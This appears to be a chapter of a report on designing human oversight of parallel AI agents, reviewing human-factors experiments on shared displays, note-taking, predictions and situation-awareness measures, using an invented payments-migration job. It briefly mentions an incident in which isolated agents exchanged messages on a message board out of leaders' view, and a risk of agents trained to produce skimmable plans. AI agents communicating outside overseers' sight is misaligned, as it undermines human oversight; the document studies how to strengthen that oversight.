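Experiments have given much weaker support for a shared picture than the field studies, which make it seem indispensable. When nuclear plants replace wall panels with personal workstations, operators concentrate on their own screens and interact less, according to Savchenko, Medema and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory. Designers add large overview displays partly to restore the crew's awareness of each other's work. But Kortschot, Jamieson and Wheeler concluded in *Efficacy of Group-View Displays in Nuclear Control Rooms* (2018) that these displays may not have the expected effects on situation awareness, communication or diagnosis, as Fernandes and colleagues report. In their view, the display's content matters more than its arrangement.

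Fernandes and colleagues' own two studies also found no significant benefit from an overview, but they provide little evidence about teamwork because they didn't test how operators share a display. Although three or four operators took part at once in the same room, each answered questions alone on a tablet, and nobody needed to point at the large screen or discuss it.

One experiment measured anticipation in teams. In *Improving Human Ground Control Performance in Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), 40 students who flew drones as a hobby worked in pairs. Each pair supervised five simulated drones for four minutes, with one partner watching the map and the other the batteries. Half the pairs shared a large touch screen and half had separate screens. Every pair did one normal run and one in which a drone's battery suddenly fell to 30%. Halfway through each run, the experimenters asked everyone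 what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next.

| People who correctly predicted what would happen next | Shared display | Separate displays |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 17 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Run with the battery fault | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The difference in the normal run could easily be due to chance (p = 0.144). For the run with the fault, the paper reports p = 0.003, but the published counts give about 0.006. Partners who talk to each other also don't give independent answers, and if they had always answered alike, p would be about 0.05. Still, the groups differed significantly on only one of the three questions, prediction, which is the ability overseers most need. Pairs with the shared display also brought more drones home after the fault (p = 0.045).

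The benefit may have come partly from having less to search through, not only from sharing. The shared display showed what the partners' tasks required, while the separate displays showed everything regardless of task.

When nothing went wrong, talking seems to have made up for having separate screens. After the fault, pairs with separate screens asked each other significantly more questions but still predicted less well. A shared display may therefore matter more for overseers who can't easily talk, such as those working from home or on different shifts. Nobody in the experiment worked in those conditions, so this is a guess.

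The same paper reviews earlier experiments with less encouraging results. In a nuclear simulation by Sebok, crews did better with an interface that included a shared overview, but that interface was also ecological, so nobody can tell which change helped. Bolstad and Endsley had pairs defend a base against aircraft. The type of display made no difference under a light workload, but under a heavy one, pairs who could see each other's full displays did worse than pairs who saw only their own displays or a reduced version of their partner's. This is a strong reason not to copy each overseer's screen onto everyone else's, and a line or two about a colleague's work is probably enough.

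### A view for three overseers

The table below imagines the shared part of the payments display at 5:45 on Saturday, when Amina, Ben and Carla are on duty.

| Part of the job | Owner | Last check | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1–4 | Amina | 5:20, Amina compared ten payments from each agent in both databases | None |
| Agents 5–8 | Ben | 5:35, Ben compared agent 7's spending with its progress | Why does agent 7 cost so much? Ben is reading its code |
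| Agents 9–12 | Carla | 3:10, Carla read agent 9's code | Agent 11 has moved no cancelled payments since 4:00. Is it skipping them? |
| Money totals | Carla | 5:00, Amina reran the sums for every currency | None |
| Connections | Amina | 5:30, Amina read the server's count | Who will pause four agents at 9:00? |

The last two rows are easy to forget. If the team divides up only the agents, the yen total has no owner. Anything on the map that depends on several agents needs its own owner.

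Each check records who made it, when, and what she compared with what, because a tick would look the same whether Amina had rerun the sums or only glanced at the screen. Carla's 3:10 check should fade on the display as it ages, like any other reading. An owner who has looked and has no doubts enters "None", so an empty cell means that nobody has said either way.

Doubts stay on the display until someone resolves them and records how. In the July incident at OpenAI, on-call staff knew about the agents' message board before the leaders responsible for incident response did. A line reading "Why are isolated agents exchanging messages?", with a name beside it, would have put the question in front of both groups, though they might still have decided that the exchange was harmless.

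The display can put each overseer's initials beside whatever she has open. If all three sets are beside agent 7, the team can see that nobody is watching the other eleven agents. An open window doesn't prove that anyone is reading it, though. Managers shouldn't use the initials to measure effort, because overseers would start opening windows just to look busy.

Overseers who aren't in the same room also need a way to point things out to each other. A designer could copy the three steps the Paris planner used. Ben could keep a concern about agent 11 in his own list, place it at the edge of Carla's screen, or put it on top of what she is doing. The last option interrupts her, so he should save it for problems that can't wait until she next looks.

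### Handing over

Paris controllers who relieved a colleague rarely needed more than a minute before they started directing traffic. They looked over the strips and the radar, and sometimes asked about a mark. Most of them also touched each strip and moved some of them as they took over. The colleague they relieved stayed nearby for about five minutes in case of trouble.

Overseers of agents will probably need longer to take over from one another than air traffic controllers do. Mackay reports that aircraft stay in a Paris sector for about 25 minutes on average, so a relief controller has little history to learn. By 6:00 on Saturday, the agents have been working for ten hours, and a decision that one agent made at 21:00 may still affect every payment that agent converts. A relief overseer has to learn about decisions like that as well as the current figures.

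Suppose Dev takes over from Carla at 6:00. He arrives 15 minutes early, as the plant operators Bainbridge described used to do. He looks at the measurements first, with Carla's notes hidden, and writes down what he expects to go wrong next. Then he opens her notes and they discuss the differences. If he expects trouble with the connections and she has been thinking only about agent 11, each learns something. Dev then accepts Carla's rows one at a time. Each row stays hers until he accepts it, so every row always has an owner.

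The three overseers shouldn't all leave at once. If Carla leaves at 6:00, Ben at 7:00 and Amina at 8:00, someone who remembers the past few hours is always on duty while a new person settles in. Amina will be gone before the agents have to release connections at 9:00, so her row includes the question of who will pause four of the agents. The overseers should name that person before she leaves, rather than hand over the question unanswered.

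The same view can help someone who joins in the middle of a crisis. Patterson and Woods (2001), in *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, note growing interest in running hazardous operations with fewer people in normal conditions. That is safe only if the specialists the team calls in can catch up quickly. A database engineer called at 4:00 could start with the open doubts and the checks behind them instead of eight hours of logs.

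### One mistake in three heads

Three people watching the same display may be no more likely to catch a problem than one. Suppose an overseer working alone has an 80% chance of noticing a problem in time. With two colleagues on duty, each may assume that someone else is watching, and look less often. If this halves each person's chance to 40%, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, which is slightly worse than one person working alone. Naming an owner for every row is meant to prevent this, but owners still have to check their own rows even when a colleague has checked them recently.

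A shared explanation can do more damage. Suppose the yen totals begin to differ and Carla writes beside them, "Late count, ignore". If her colleagues believe it, the display has spread her mistake to everyone. Let *m* be the chance that one overseer misses the problem on her own, *n* the number of overseers, and *c* the chance that a wrong explanation convinces them all. Then:

chance that everyone misses it = *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ⁿ

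In an invented example, three overseers each independently miss a problem half the time, so all three miss it 12.5% of the time. If there is also a 20% chance of a wrong explanation that convinces them all, that rises to 30%. Doubling the team to six lowers it only to about 21%, and no number of extra people can bring it below 20%. This is why a team gains more from making a shared mistake less likely than from adding another overseer.

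This is the cockpit's wrong-card problem again, and the remedy is similar. A colleague who checks Carla's explanation should go back to the two databases rather than rely on her note. The display should keep the measured totals visible beside the note so that it doesn't replace them. It also helps that Dev writes his own prediction before he reads hers, because once he has seen "Late count, ignore", he can't easily judge the yen totals afresh.

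Carla can also make her explanation easier to prove wrong. If the count is late, the difference should disappear when the next count arrives, so she could write, "Late count, should match by 6:15". At 6:15 the display can compare the totals again and, if they still differ, reopen the doubt under Dev's name.

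## Keeping part of the reasoning in the overseer's hands

Dev, the relief overseer, writes down what he expects to go wrong before he reads Carla's notes, so he has to work out the state of the payments job for himself. Most features of a good display spare overseers that effort. They add up the records, track who checked what and show which agent is stuck. This saves time, but overseers may lose some of the thinking that taught them how the work was going.

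### More finished work, but no more control

In August 2026, Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot, which combines their dashboard with a planning tool and a log, on 16 developers from their own company. All but one described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. Each developer spent up to 20 minutes on each of two small apps. They used ParallelPilot for one app and only GitHub Copilot for the other. Copilot is a coding assistant they could run in several sessions at once. Half used ParallelPilot first.

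Each app came with six tasks. Two changed the same file, a third needed the result of a fourth, and one required a decision about the product. ParallelPilot's planning tool pointed out such conflicts and proposed which agent should do each task and in what order. Each agent's card on the dashboard linked to a summary of its work and to its terminal.

| | Copilot only | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
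| Tasks finished (of 6) | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking the agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Awareness of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Awareness of what each agent was doing | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Feeling of control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last five rows are the developers' own ratings, from 1 to 7. Throughput rose by 63%, and developers felt much better informed about the job as a whole. They felt somewhat better informed about each agent, but this difference narrowly missed significance after Long and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons (q = 0.057). The small rises in control and in success at redirecting agents were not significant. When asked which setup made the agents' work easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose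 ParallelPilot and three chose Copilot alone.

Some of the developers' remarks suggest a reason. Two said that normally, each time they switched sessions, they had to reconstruct what the agent was doing and how far it had got, which fixed it in their memory. With ParallelPilot they could read a summary instead. One developer described this as "giving up my internal representation", another said they were "not thinking as hard", and a third said, "I feel like I'm getting dumber." A fourth noticed that they tended to keep going forward and ask the agents fewer follow-up questions.

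These remarks come from a few people, and the ratings of control didn't fall. Developers may also have learned something from using ParallelPilot. Six of the eight who used it first said they then applied what they had learned when they had only Copilot, for example by asking which tasks would change the same file.

The trial doesn't establish whether the developers understood less. Long and colleagues checked that each finished task corresponded to a real change in the code, but they didn't require anyone to review that code and didn't test how well people understood it. Developers who skipped a careful review would have finished sooner without lowering their scores. The awareness ratings are also weak evidence, because developers can feel well informed when they aren't.

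Long and colleagues also did not test the dashboard separately from the planning tool and the log. In an exploratory analysis, developers who reported the largest gains in planning and coordination also tended to gain most in output, while those who reported the largest gains in monitoring tended to *feel* more efficient. With only 16 people, the analysis is weak evidence, but it suggests that the planning tool may account for more of the 63% than the dashboard does.

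Twenty minutes is also short enough that a developer can probably remember what three agents are doing with or without a log. Over the 46 hours of the payments job, a log would help more, but an overseer who had stopped working things out for herself would also have more time to lose touch with the work.

### Were the strips worth marking?

Air traffic researchers had a similar argument about flight progress strips around 1990, when the US Federal Aviation Administration planned to replace paper strips with an electronic list. V. D. Hopkin, a British human factors researcher, warned against automating the marking and moving of strips without considering how these actions helped controllers remember. He argued that a controller who chose to push a strip out of line would more easily recall why he had done so and what he still had to do.

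Vortac, Edwards and colleagues tested this in *Automation and Cognition in Air Traffic Control* (1994) with 20 experienced controllers who taught at the FAA's academy. Ten, chosen at random, used strips as usual and made 127 marks on average in one half-hour period of simulated traffic. The other ten had strips with only four of the usual 31 items of flight data. The researchers had glued the strip holders together, and these controllers weren't allowed to write on or touch the strips. They could still call up flight details on the computer.

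Overall, an expert rated the two groups' work about equally. The groups also did about equally well at recalling aircraft, finding strips and answering the telephone, but they differed on two tests of looking ahead.

In the first test, three pilots each made a request before their aircraft had entered the controller's airspace, so the controller had to tell them to stand by and then had to remember to answer them later. Controllers with the restricted strips remembered significantly more of these requests. They also tended to grant them sooner (p = 0.07).

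For the other test, the researchers stopped the traffic and asked each controller to draw the path every aircraft would take over the next ten minutes. They then restarted the traffic and compared the drawings with what the controllers did. The table shows how many aircraft the researchers could use for the comparison.

| | Normal strips | Restricted strips |
|---|---|---|
| Planned a turn and made it | 14 | 16 |
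| Planned a turn but didn't make it | 1 | 3 |
| Made a turn without having planned it | 13 | 4 |
| Neither planned nor made a turn | 7 | 13 |

Controllers with restricted strips had planned 16 of the 20 turns they made (80%), against 14 of 27 (52%) for those with normal strips. Vortac and colleagues call this better planning, but they suggest that, alternatively, controllers with normal strips may have noticed more quickly when an aircraft needed an unplanned turn. In the earlier half-hour period, those with restricted strips finished with 1.1 more route changes still to make, which fits the second explanation.

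The test also measured how well controllers predicted their own instructions. An overseer has to predict what agents will do, which is harder because she doesn't choose their next step. The percentages are therefore weaker evidence about anticipation than they appear to be.

Koenig (1996), in *Air Traffic Controllers Operate Successfully Without Flight Progress Strips in Study*, summarises a 1993 study by Vortac and colleagues with the same pattern of results. The two publications probably describe one experiment, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

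Vortac and colleagues doubt that less paperwork fully explains why controllers remembered more without their notes. If less paperwork had freed their attention, controllers with restricted strips should have answered the telephone faster, but they took slightly longer (27.7 seconds against 23.1, not a significant difference). Vortac and colleagues suggest that freedom from strip work let controllers take a more strategic view of the traffic, a hypothesis they say still needs testing. The restricted strips also carried much less information, so the experiment can't separate the effect of not writing from the effect of having less to read.

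### Who benefits from writing things down

Zingale, Gromelski and colleagues (1993), in *Influence of individual experience and flight strips on air traffic controller memory*, found that writing on flight strips helped some controllers. Eight controllers each handled two periods of traffic on a fairly simple simulator, writing on their strips in one period but not the other. Twice in each period, the researchers covered the screen and asked where each aircraft was and what instruction the controller had last given it.

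Writing made no significant difference to the controllers' answers or to how well they handled traffic. But controllers with little experience of video games remembered significantly more when they could write, while those with more experience did equally well either way. Controllers had to type their instructions into the simulator instead of speaking them, and Zingale and colleagues suggest that people unused to such equipment had less attention to spare for remembering. That is plausible, but the researchers split eight people into two groups after the fact and ran many comparisons, so the finding needs repeating. The strips that controllers could write on also had arrows showing whether each aircraft was arriving, departing or passing through, which the other strips lacked.

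A designer can learn more from what the controllers chose to write down. They noted 89% of their altitude changes but only 4% of their turns. One reason is that their job requires them to record altitudes. Another is that they could see an aircraft turning on the radar, but not the altitude they had cleared it to reach. The radar showed only its current altitude and whether it was climbing.

A later experiment also suggests that strips matter most for things the screen doesn't show. In *Reduced Flight Progress Strips in En Route ATC Mixed Environments* (Durso, Truitt and colleagues, 1998), 20 pairs of controllers in Minneapolis used either standard strips or smaller ones with less information and less room to write. Part of their airspace had no radar coverage. Experts judged that the controllers handled aircraft outside radar coverage less well with the smaller strips, but not aircraft on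 radar. The controllers' ratings of their own performance didn't reflect the difference, so a team shouldn't rely on overseers to notice what they lose when a tool takes away their notes. The smaller print and missing data may have contributed to the result, along with the reduced space for writing.

### Which bookkeeping to automate

Together, these experiments support a fairly good rule for dividing bookkeeping between the display and the overseer. The display should record anything it can measure, and the overseer should write down what it can't, such as what she expects, what she doubts and why she gave an instruction. She doesn't need to copy down the number of records moved every half hour, just as controllers rarely wrote down turns that were visible on the radar. "Switched agent 7 to the cheaper model, so watch for conversion mistakes" is a useful note because it includes a reason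 and a prediction.

Notes should also be optional most of the time. In Vortac and colleagues' experiment, controllers with normal strips had to keep a legal record, whether or not it helped them think. Some controllers prefer to choose what to write. Koenig reports that when Albright and colleagues replaced the strips with a notepad, 11 of the 20 controllers said they preferred the notepad.

This rule doesn't fully address developers' reports that reconstructing an agent's progress had kept them familiar with it. That reconstruction is bookkeeping that a display can take over. Controllers seemed to suffer little from losing their strip work, so why should developers be different?

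The most likely answer is that the controllers still had to control the traffic. Those with restricted strips issued an average of 53 spoken commands, close to the 58 issued by controllers with normal strips. They had less paperwork but still decided where every aircraft went. A developer whose agents write the code has already handed over most of the equivalent work. If a tool also does the planning and tracking, she may have little left to do that requires her to understand the job.

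### Directing the work or watching it

In an experiment published in 2001, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman had air traffic controllers handle simulated traffic in some periods and only monitor it in others. In heavy traffic, the controllers were worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they were only monitoring. Similarly, in the experiment with thirty people on levels of automation, those who no longer carried out decisions themselves recovered less well when the automation failed.

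Active control may help partly because it gives the controller information. A controller who has just told a pilot to descend knows what that aircraft will do next, while someone who is only watching has to find out. A display could provide some of this information by listing each agent's next planned steps. The rest of the advantage may come from the effort of deciding, which a list can't replace. A better display would be enough if information explained most of the advantage, but overseers would need some real work to do if most of it came from deciding. The experiments don't show how much each contributes.

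In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseers need more than a better display. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because using AI agents for long periods wears down the attention, judgment and skill that oversight depends on. Better tools are necessary, in their view, but explanations and logs are of little use to someone who has stopped reading critically. They want developers to build moments of deliberate effort into their tools, and employers to provide breaks, rotation and practice.

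Their paper presents an argument but no experiment, and some of the research they cite is only distantly related to overseeing agents, such as a study that found reduced connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model. They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to oversee agents.

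### Predicting the next step

Mitchell and colleagues propose, among other measures, that people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to agree with a suggestion seen before forming one's own opinion. An overseer could do the equivalent by predicting an agent's next step before opening its plan or summary.

The prediction should be about something the display can't calculate. Asking Carla how many records the agents will have moved by 4:00 is pointless, because a program can calculate that from the current rate. Instead, the display could show her that agent 11 is about to reach its first cancelled payments and prompt her to predict what it will do with them. If she writes that it will copy them and keep the "cancelled" mark, but it skips them, she can compare what happened with what she expected. Without a prediction,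 she might see only that the agent was still running.

All the live figures can stay on the screen, and only the agent's plan needs to stay hidden until she has written a line. She should be able to skip the question, because in an emergency she may need the plan at once.

Writing a prediction takes perhaps a minute. A more serious drawback is that people can become attached to what they have written, so Carla should also note what would prove her wrong, as with her explanations on the shared display. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a similar prompt for high-stakes moments, "what evidence would change your mind?"

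There is little direct evidence that making predictions helps overseers. Vortac and colleagues had air traffic controllers draw future flight paths to measure their planning, but didn't test whether drawing the paths improved it.

### Recording a doubt

Writing down a doubt takes less time, perhaps half a minute, and the overseer does it only when she has one. Some evidence supports letting her use her own words. Vortac and colleagues cite an experiment by Lansdale, Simpson and Stroud in which people remembered filed information better when they composed the labels themselves than when a computer generated them. So a blank line is probably better than a menu of standard concerns, and an agent shouldn't draft the note for her. However, the experiment tested memory for filed information, so it doesn't show that using her own words would help an overseer notice doubts.

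Controllers who could write on their paper strips forgot more of the pilots' requests than controllers who couldn't. A paper strip can hold a reminder, but someone still has to look at it at the right time. An electronic display can show the reminder at that time. If Carla writes "Check cancelled payments when agent 11 reaches March", the display can show her the note when the agent reaches the March records.

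Notes lose their value if managers demand a certain number of them. An overseer who has to enter a doubt every hour will soon write "watch agent 7" out of habit. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people ask for more information as the stakes rise, since someone who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. They also warn that such tracking is workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. Tracking predictions and doubts raises the same problems. If a manager used them in performance reviews, overseers would make only safe predictions and record only doubts they could easily resolve.

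### Reviewing a plan

Reviewing a plan requires the overseer to think about the whole job before it starts. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single requests, though some of those rejections are ordinary revisions. In the ParallelPilot trial, developers rated their understanding of the dependencies between tasks at 5.50, up from 3.44, and the clarity of their plan at 5.00, up from 3.63. A model had drafted the plan, so people can apparently gain a better sense of the work from a plan they didn't write.

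But a finished plan is also easy to accept. One developer thought ParallelPilot was better than they were at deciding what to run in parallel, and people who trust a tool that much have little reason to look for its mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also worry about a potential loop in the longer term. If companies train agents on people's approvals, careless approvals could reward confident plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely.

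Before opening the plan, the overseer can make her review more demanding by writing down the two or three steps that worry her most. For the payments job, she might write "currencies, cancelled payments, customers on Saturday morning". She will then notice if the plan has no step for one of these. The experiments with incomplete fault diagrams suggest that the omission would be much harder to see if she read the plan first.

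Ten minutes is reasonable for reviewing a plan of this size, and the agent has to wait while she reads. If several agents will follow the same plan, one review can cover them all.

### Doing some of the work

Having overseers do part of the job themselves demands the most effort from them of any option, but it also has the best experimental support. That support comes from people who stayed in control for whole sessions, and nobody has shown that doing a small share of the work brings a similar benefit. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, so that someone in the organisation still understands it well enough to oversee it. They also suggest moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

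An overseer can't move a useful share of 12 million payments by hand, but she can learn a lot from moving a few. Suppose the company takes payments in six currencies. Before the agents start, she converts one ordinary and one cancelled payment in each currency, which takes 36 minutes at three minutes per payment. When she reaches the yen, she has to decide how to convert an amount that has no cents. She will probably then remember to check how the agents handle yen, and ¥50 in the new database will look wrong to her.

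The choice of payments matters more than the number. Twelve ordinary dollar payments would take just as long, and she would learn nothing about yen or cancellations. In a programming job, the equivalent might be writing one test for the part that worries her most, or writing the code that the rest depends on.

An overseer who spends 36 minutes converting payments while the agents are running will miss two of her 15-minute scans, so she should do it before they start or while a colleague is watching. Relief overseers such as Dev could convert two or three payments before taking over, because Carla can give him her notes but not the experience of doing the work.

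### What the four tasks cost

The table adds up the time for one overseer of the payments job during an eight-hour shift. All the times are assumptions that a team should replace with its own.

| Task | Time in the shift | Best evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two predictions an hour | 16 minutes | Little direct evidence | She defends her prediction |
| Six doubts | 3 minutes | People remember labels they write themselves | Notes become routine |
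| Four plans reviewed | 40 minutes | Developers reported understanding the work better | A tidy plan hides an omission |
| Twelve payments converted by hand | 36 minutes | Active control improves detection of conflicts | She isn't watching the agents |

Together, the four tasks take 95 minutes, or about a fifth of the shift. Scanning all twelve agents every 15 minutes takes another 13%. The overseer reviews plans and converts payments mostly at the start of the job, so on later shifts the remaining two tasks, the predictions and doubts, take only 19 minutes, or 4%.

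Overseers may still resist. Fourteen of the 16 developers preferred ParallelPilot to their current setup, but one who preferred Copilot alone complained partly about the time ParallelPilot took to set up. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI. An overseer may well be right to find a prompt annoying if it is about something trivial.

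Designers should therefore ask for this effort only where a mistake would do serious harm and be hard to reverse. Long and colleagues point out that a change to a database's structure and a small code fix shouldn't get the same treatment by default. The overseer could review the plan for the database change and do a little of the work herself, and let automatic tests check the code fix.

Overseers will probably answer a prompt that appears every half hour with less and less care, just as Anthropic's testers checked permission prompts less carefully as a session went on. A better design asks for a prediction when an event changes the work, such as an agent reaching a new kind of payment or switching to another model. If no such event happens for two hours, the display doesn't need to ask for a prediction during that time.

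## Testing whether a display improves anticipation

Overseers write down predictions to stay involved. A team can also test its display by comparing these predictions with what the agents then do, though most teams will be tempted to measure something easier.

### Measures that mislead

Satisfaction and throughput are the easiest outcomes to measure, but in the ParallelPilot trial both were high without a significant gain in control. Throughput can even rise because overseers have stopped checking. A trial should still measure any loss of throughput, since a display isn't useful if overseers catch every problem only by keeping the agents halted.

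How well informed overseers feel may be a poor guide to what they know. Researchers often measure this feeling with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which people rate their own understanding and the demands on their attention. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which brings together 14 earlier reviews, reports that most studies comparing SART with tests of what people knew found no significant correlation. The ratings seem to vary with confidence and workload, and people who have just done well may overrate their awareness.

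In one experiment, higher self-ratings even went with worse performance. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, had 12 air traffic control instructors handle simulated traffic. The higher the instructors rated their own understanding, the more actions they still had to take when the traffic stopped. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so. An overseer under that illusion might still rate her display highly.

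### Five measures that fit

The examples in the table come from the invented hour, in which the records agent fills the disk.

| Measure | How to count it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | Right agent, right problem, roughly the right time | At 9:20: "The records agent will fill the disk by 9:45" |
| Time gained | From the first correct prediction to the first alert or request about the problem | 22 minutes, from 9:20 to 9:42 |
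| Planted faults caught | Share that overseers stop before harm | She pauses the copying before the backups go |
| False interventions | Stops or corrections of work that was going well, per hour | She halts the export agent to be safe |
| Quality of the intervention | Marks from experts who don't know which arrangement she used | Adding storage scores higher than stopping all three agents |

Planted faults are harmless problems that the experimenter inserts. If a fault would never trigger an alert, the experimenter measures the time gained up to the moment when harm would occur, rather than up to the alert.

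Overseers who never predict a problem should count as having gained no time. Durso and colleagues left out undetected errors when calculating reaction times, which is common practice but can mislead. Suppose overseers using one tool catch two faults in ten, each within a minute, and overseers using another catch eight in ten, after five minutes on average. If the analysis leaves out the misses, the first tool looks at least five times as fast.

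A test should count false interventions as well as missed faults, because an overseer who refuses everything catches every fault. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

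Acting on a correct prediction can also keep it from coming true. If the overseer foresees that the disk will fill and adds storage, the disk never fills, and a careless scorer would mark her wrong. The experimenter therefore needs to test predictions on recorded runs in which nobody intervened. Recordings also ensure that everyone in the trial sees the same agent behavior.

### Freezing the task: SAGAT

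Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what people have in mind at a moment they can't predict, and it could be used with overseers of AI agents.

1. The experimenter lists what overseers need to know and writes questions about the present, its meaning and the future. For example: "Which agent has spent most of its budget?", "Is any agent using something up faster than it is getting through its work?" and "Which agent will need a person next, and why?"
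2. The overseer works as usual until, at a random moment, the agents stop and her screens go blank.
3. She answers some of the questions from memory.
4. The screens come back and the work resumes. The experimenter repeats this several times in a session.
5. The experimenter compares her answers with the records, and her predictions with what the agents did next.

Endsley's work suggests that the test is less sensitive when researchers freeze the task only once or twice, wait until the end to ask questions, or combine all the answers into one score.

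Having overseers answer from memory is a drawback when testing a display. An overseer with a good display has little reason to memorise exact figures, so questions about them would make a good display score badly. Asking "What will go wrong next?" is fairer, because an overseer who is looking ahead should already have an answer.

### Asking while the work runs: SPAM

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Durso and colleagues developed, leaves everything running and in view.

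1. A call or message tells the overseer that a question is waiting. She accepts it when she can, and the delay gives a rough measure of how busy she is.
2. The experimenter asks one short question and starts a clock.
3. She may look at anything on her screens before she answers.
4. The experimenter records whether she was right and how long she took. A quick correct answer suggests that she knew it already or knew where to look.

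In Durso and colleagues' experiment, controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up the telephone and about four more to answer.

SPAM gives credit for knowing where to find information, so it suits the idea that overseers can rely on a display for some of what they would otherwise have to remember. But it would favour the display in any comparison with a query tool, because an overseer with the display can read off how much disk space is left, while one with the query tool has to type a question. That convenience doesn't show that the display improves anticipation. Questions about the future are a better comparison because neither overseer can simply look up the answer.

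A question can also reveal the fault. "Will the disk fill before the copying ends?" would prompt any overseer to check the disk, so the wording has to stay open. Even open questions take attention. In *Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026), 50 psychology students with no experience of air traffic control ran a simulation of it, and most took a call with three questions every two minutes. In the first session, students who received no calls let the fewest aircraft come too close together, and those asked about the future let the most. Occasional questions would probably disrupt experienced overseers less.

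### What the answers predict

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared two of these measures, SAGAT and SPAM. SAGAT detected the expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. SPAM did so in 64% of studies. Both methods predicted performance. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload, while none of 11 found this for SAGAT.

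SAGAT is Endsley's own method, which is a reason for some caution. Studies that find no difference are also less likely to be published, which would make both tests look better than they are. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found little evidence that SAGAT gives consistent results, and in one study of nursing students the consistency between questions ranged from poor to acceptable.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and performance. An overseer can foresee a problem and still respond wrongly, so a trial needs planted faults to test how overseers respond, as well as questions about what they expect to happen.

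There is much less evidence on questions about the future, but it is more interesting. Durso and colleagues used both methods on the same 12 instructors, asking three questions about the present and three about the future in each half-hour scenario. With SAGAT, instructors who answered more of the future questions correctly had fewer actions left to take at the end, while those who did better on the present questions had more. Scores on the two kinds of question, together with the instructors' ratings of their own effort, explained 74% of the variation in the number of actions left.

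Four instructors answered questions about the present well and questions about the future badly, and they finished with 24 actions remaining on average. Two had the opposite pattern and finished with eight. With SPAM, slower answers about the future also went with more unfinished work, but the relationship explained only about 12% of the variation and wasn't statistically significant (p < 0.14).

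Twelve people are far too few to settle this, and the statistical method included weak predictors. The result is still a good reason to score present and future questions separately. If attention to the present can reduce attention to the future, a combined score might show no difference between two displays that affect overseers in opposite ways.

Durso and colleagues also planted errors in separate scenarios, such as a pilot reading back an instruction incorrectly. The instructors caught about half. Catching them helped predict an expert's rating of the instructors' work, but not the number of unfinished actions. Durso and colleagues suspect that catching such errors depends mainly on awareness of the present. A misheard altitude, for example, is wrong as soon as the pilot repeats it. A planted fault needs a long warning interval, like the disk's, to test anticipation.

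### Scoring a forecast

A plain yes or no discards the overseer's doubts. It is better to ask how likely each agent is to run into trouble within a set time, and to score the answers with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the trouble occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose three overseers make forecasts about four agents for the next two hours, and only agent 7 runs into trouble.

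| Agent | Outcome | Amina | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10% | 70% | 0% |
| 6 | 0 | 20% | 70% | 0% |
| 7 | 1 | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| 8 | 0 | 10% | 70% | 0% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.04** | **0.39** | **0.25** |

Amina's squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.0375. Ben also gave agent 7 70%, but his average is higher because he suspected all the other agents too.

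Amina also gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. If she believes the chance is 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 100%, it worsens to 0.30.

When trouble is rare, Carla can score well without looking at the screen, because she expects nothing to go wrong and is nearly always right. If one forecast in a hundred involved trouble, she would score 0.01. The experimenter should therefore compare each score with that of someone who knows only the usual rate of trouble. In the table, that person would forecast 25% for every agent and score 0.19. Amina does much better than this, and Ben and Carla do worse.

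Amina should also write down what she expects, because the score doesn't show whether she was right about the cause. In a team, an average score can hide that the person who needed to foresee a problem missed it. The National Academies define a team's situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness their responsibilities require. If Carla is responsible for the money totals and only Ben foresees the yen problem, the experimenter should record that Carla missed it.

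### A trial with three arms

Suppose a company builds a test copy of the payments job, with invented customers and few enough of them to finish in one shift. It randomly assigns pairs of overseers to three arrangements.

| Arm | What the pair works with |
|---|---|
| Approval queue | Requests for risky actions, and alerts when a reading passes a limit |
| Query tool | Searchable records, and a tool that answers questions about them |
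| Display | One continuous display that both partners see and can annotate |

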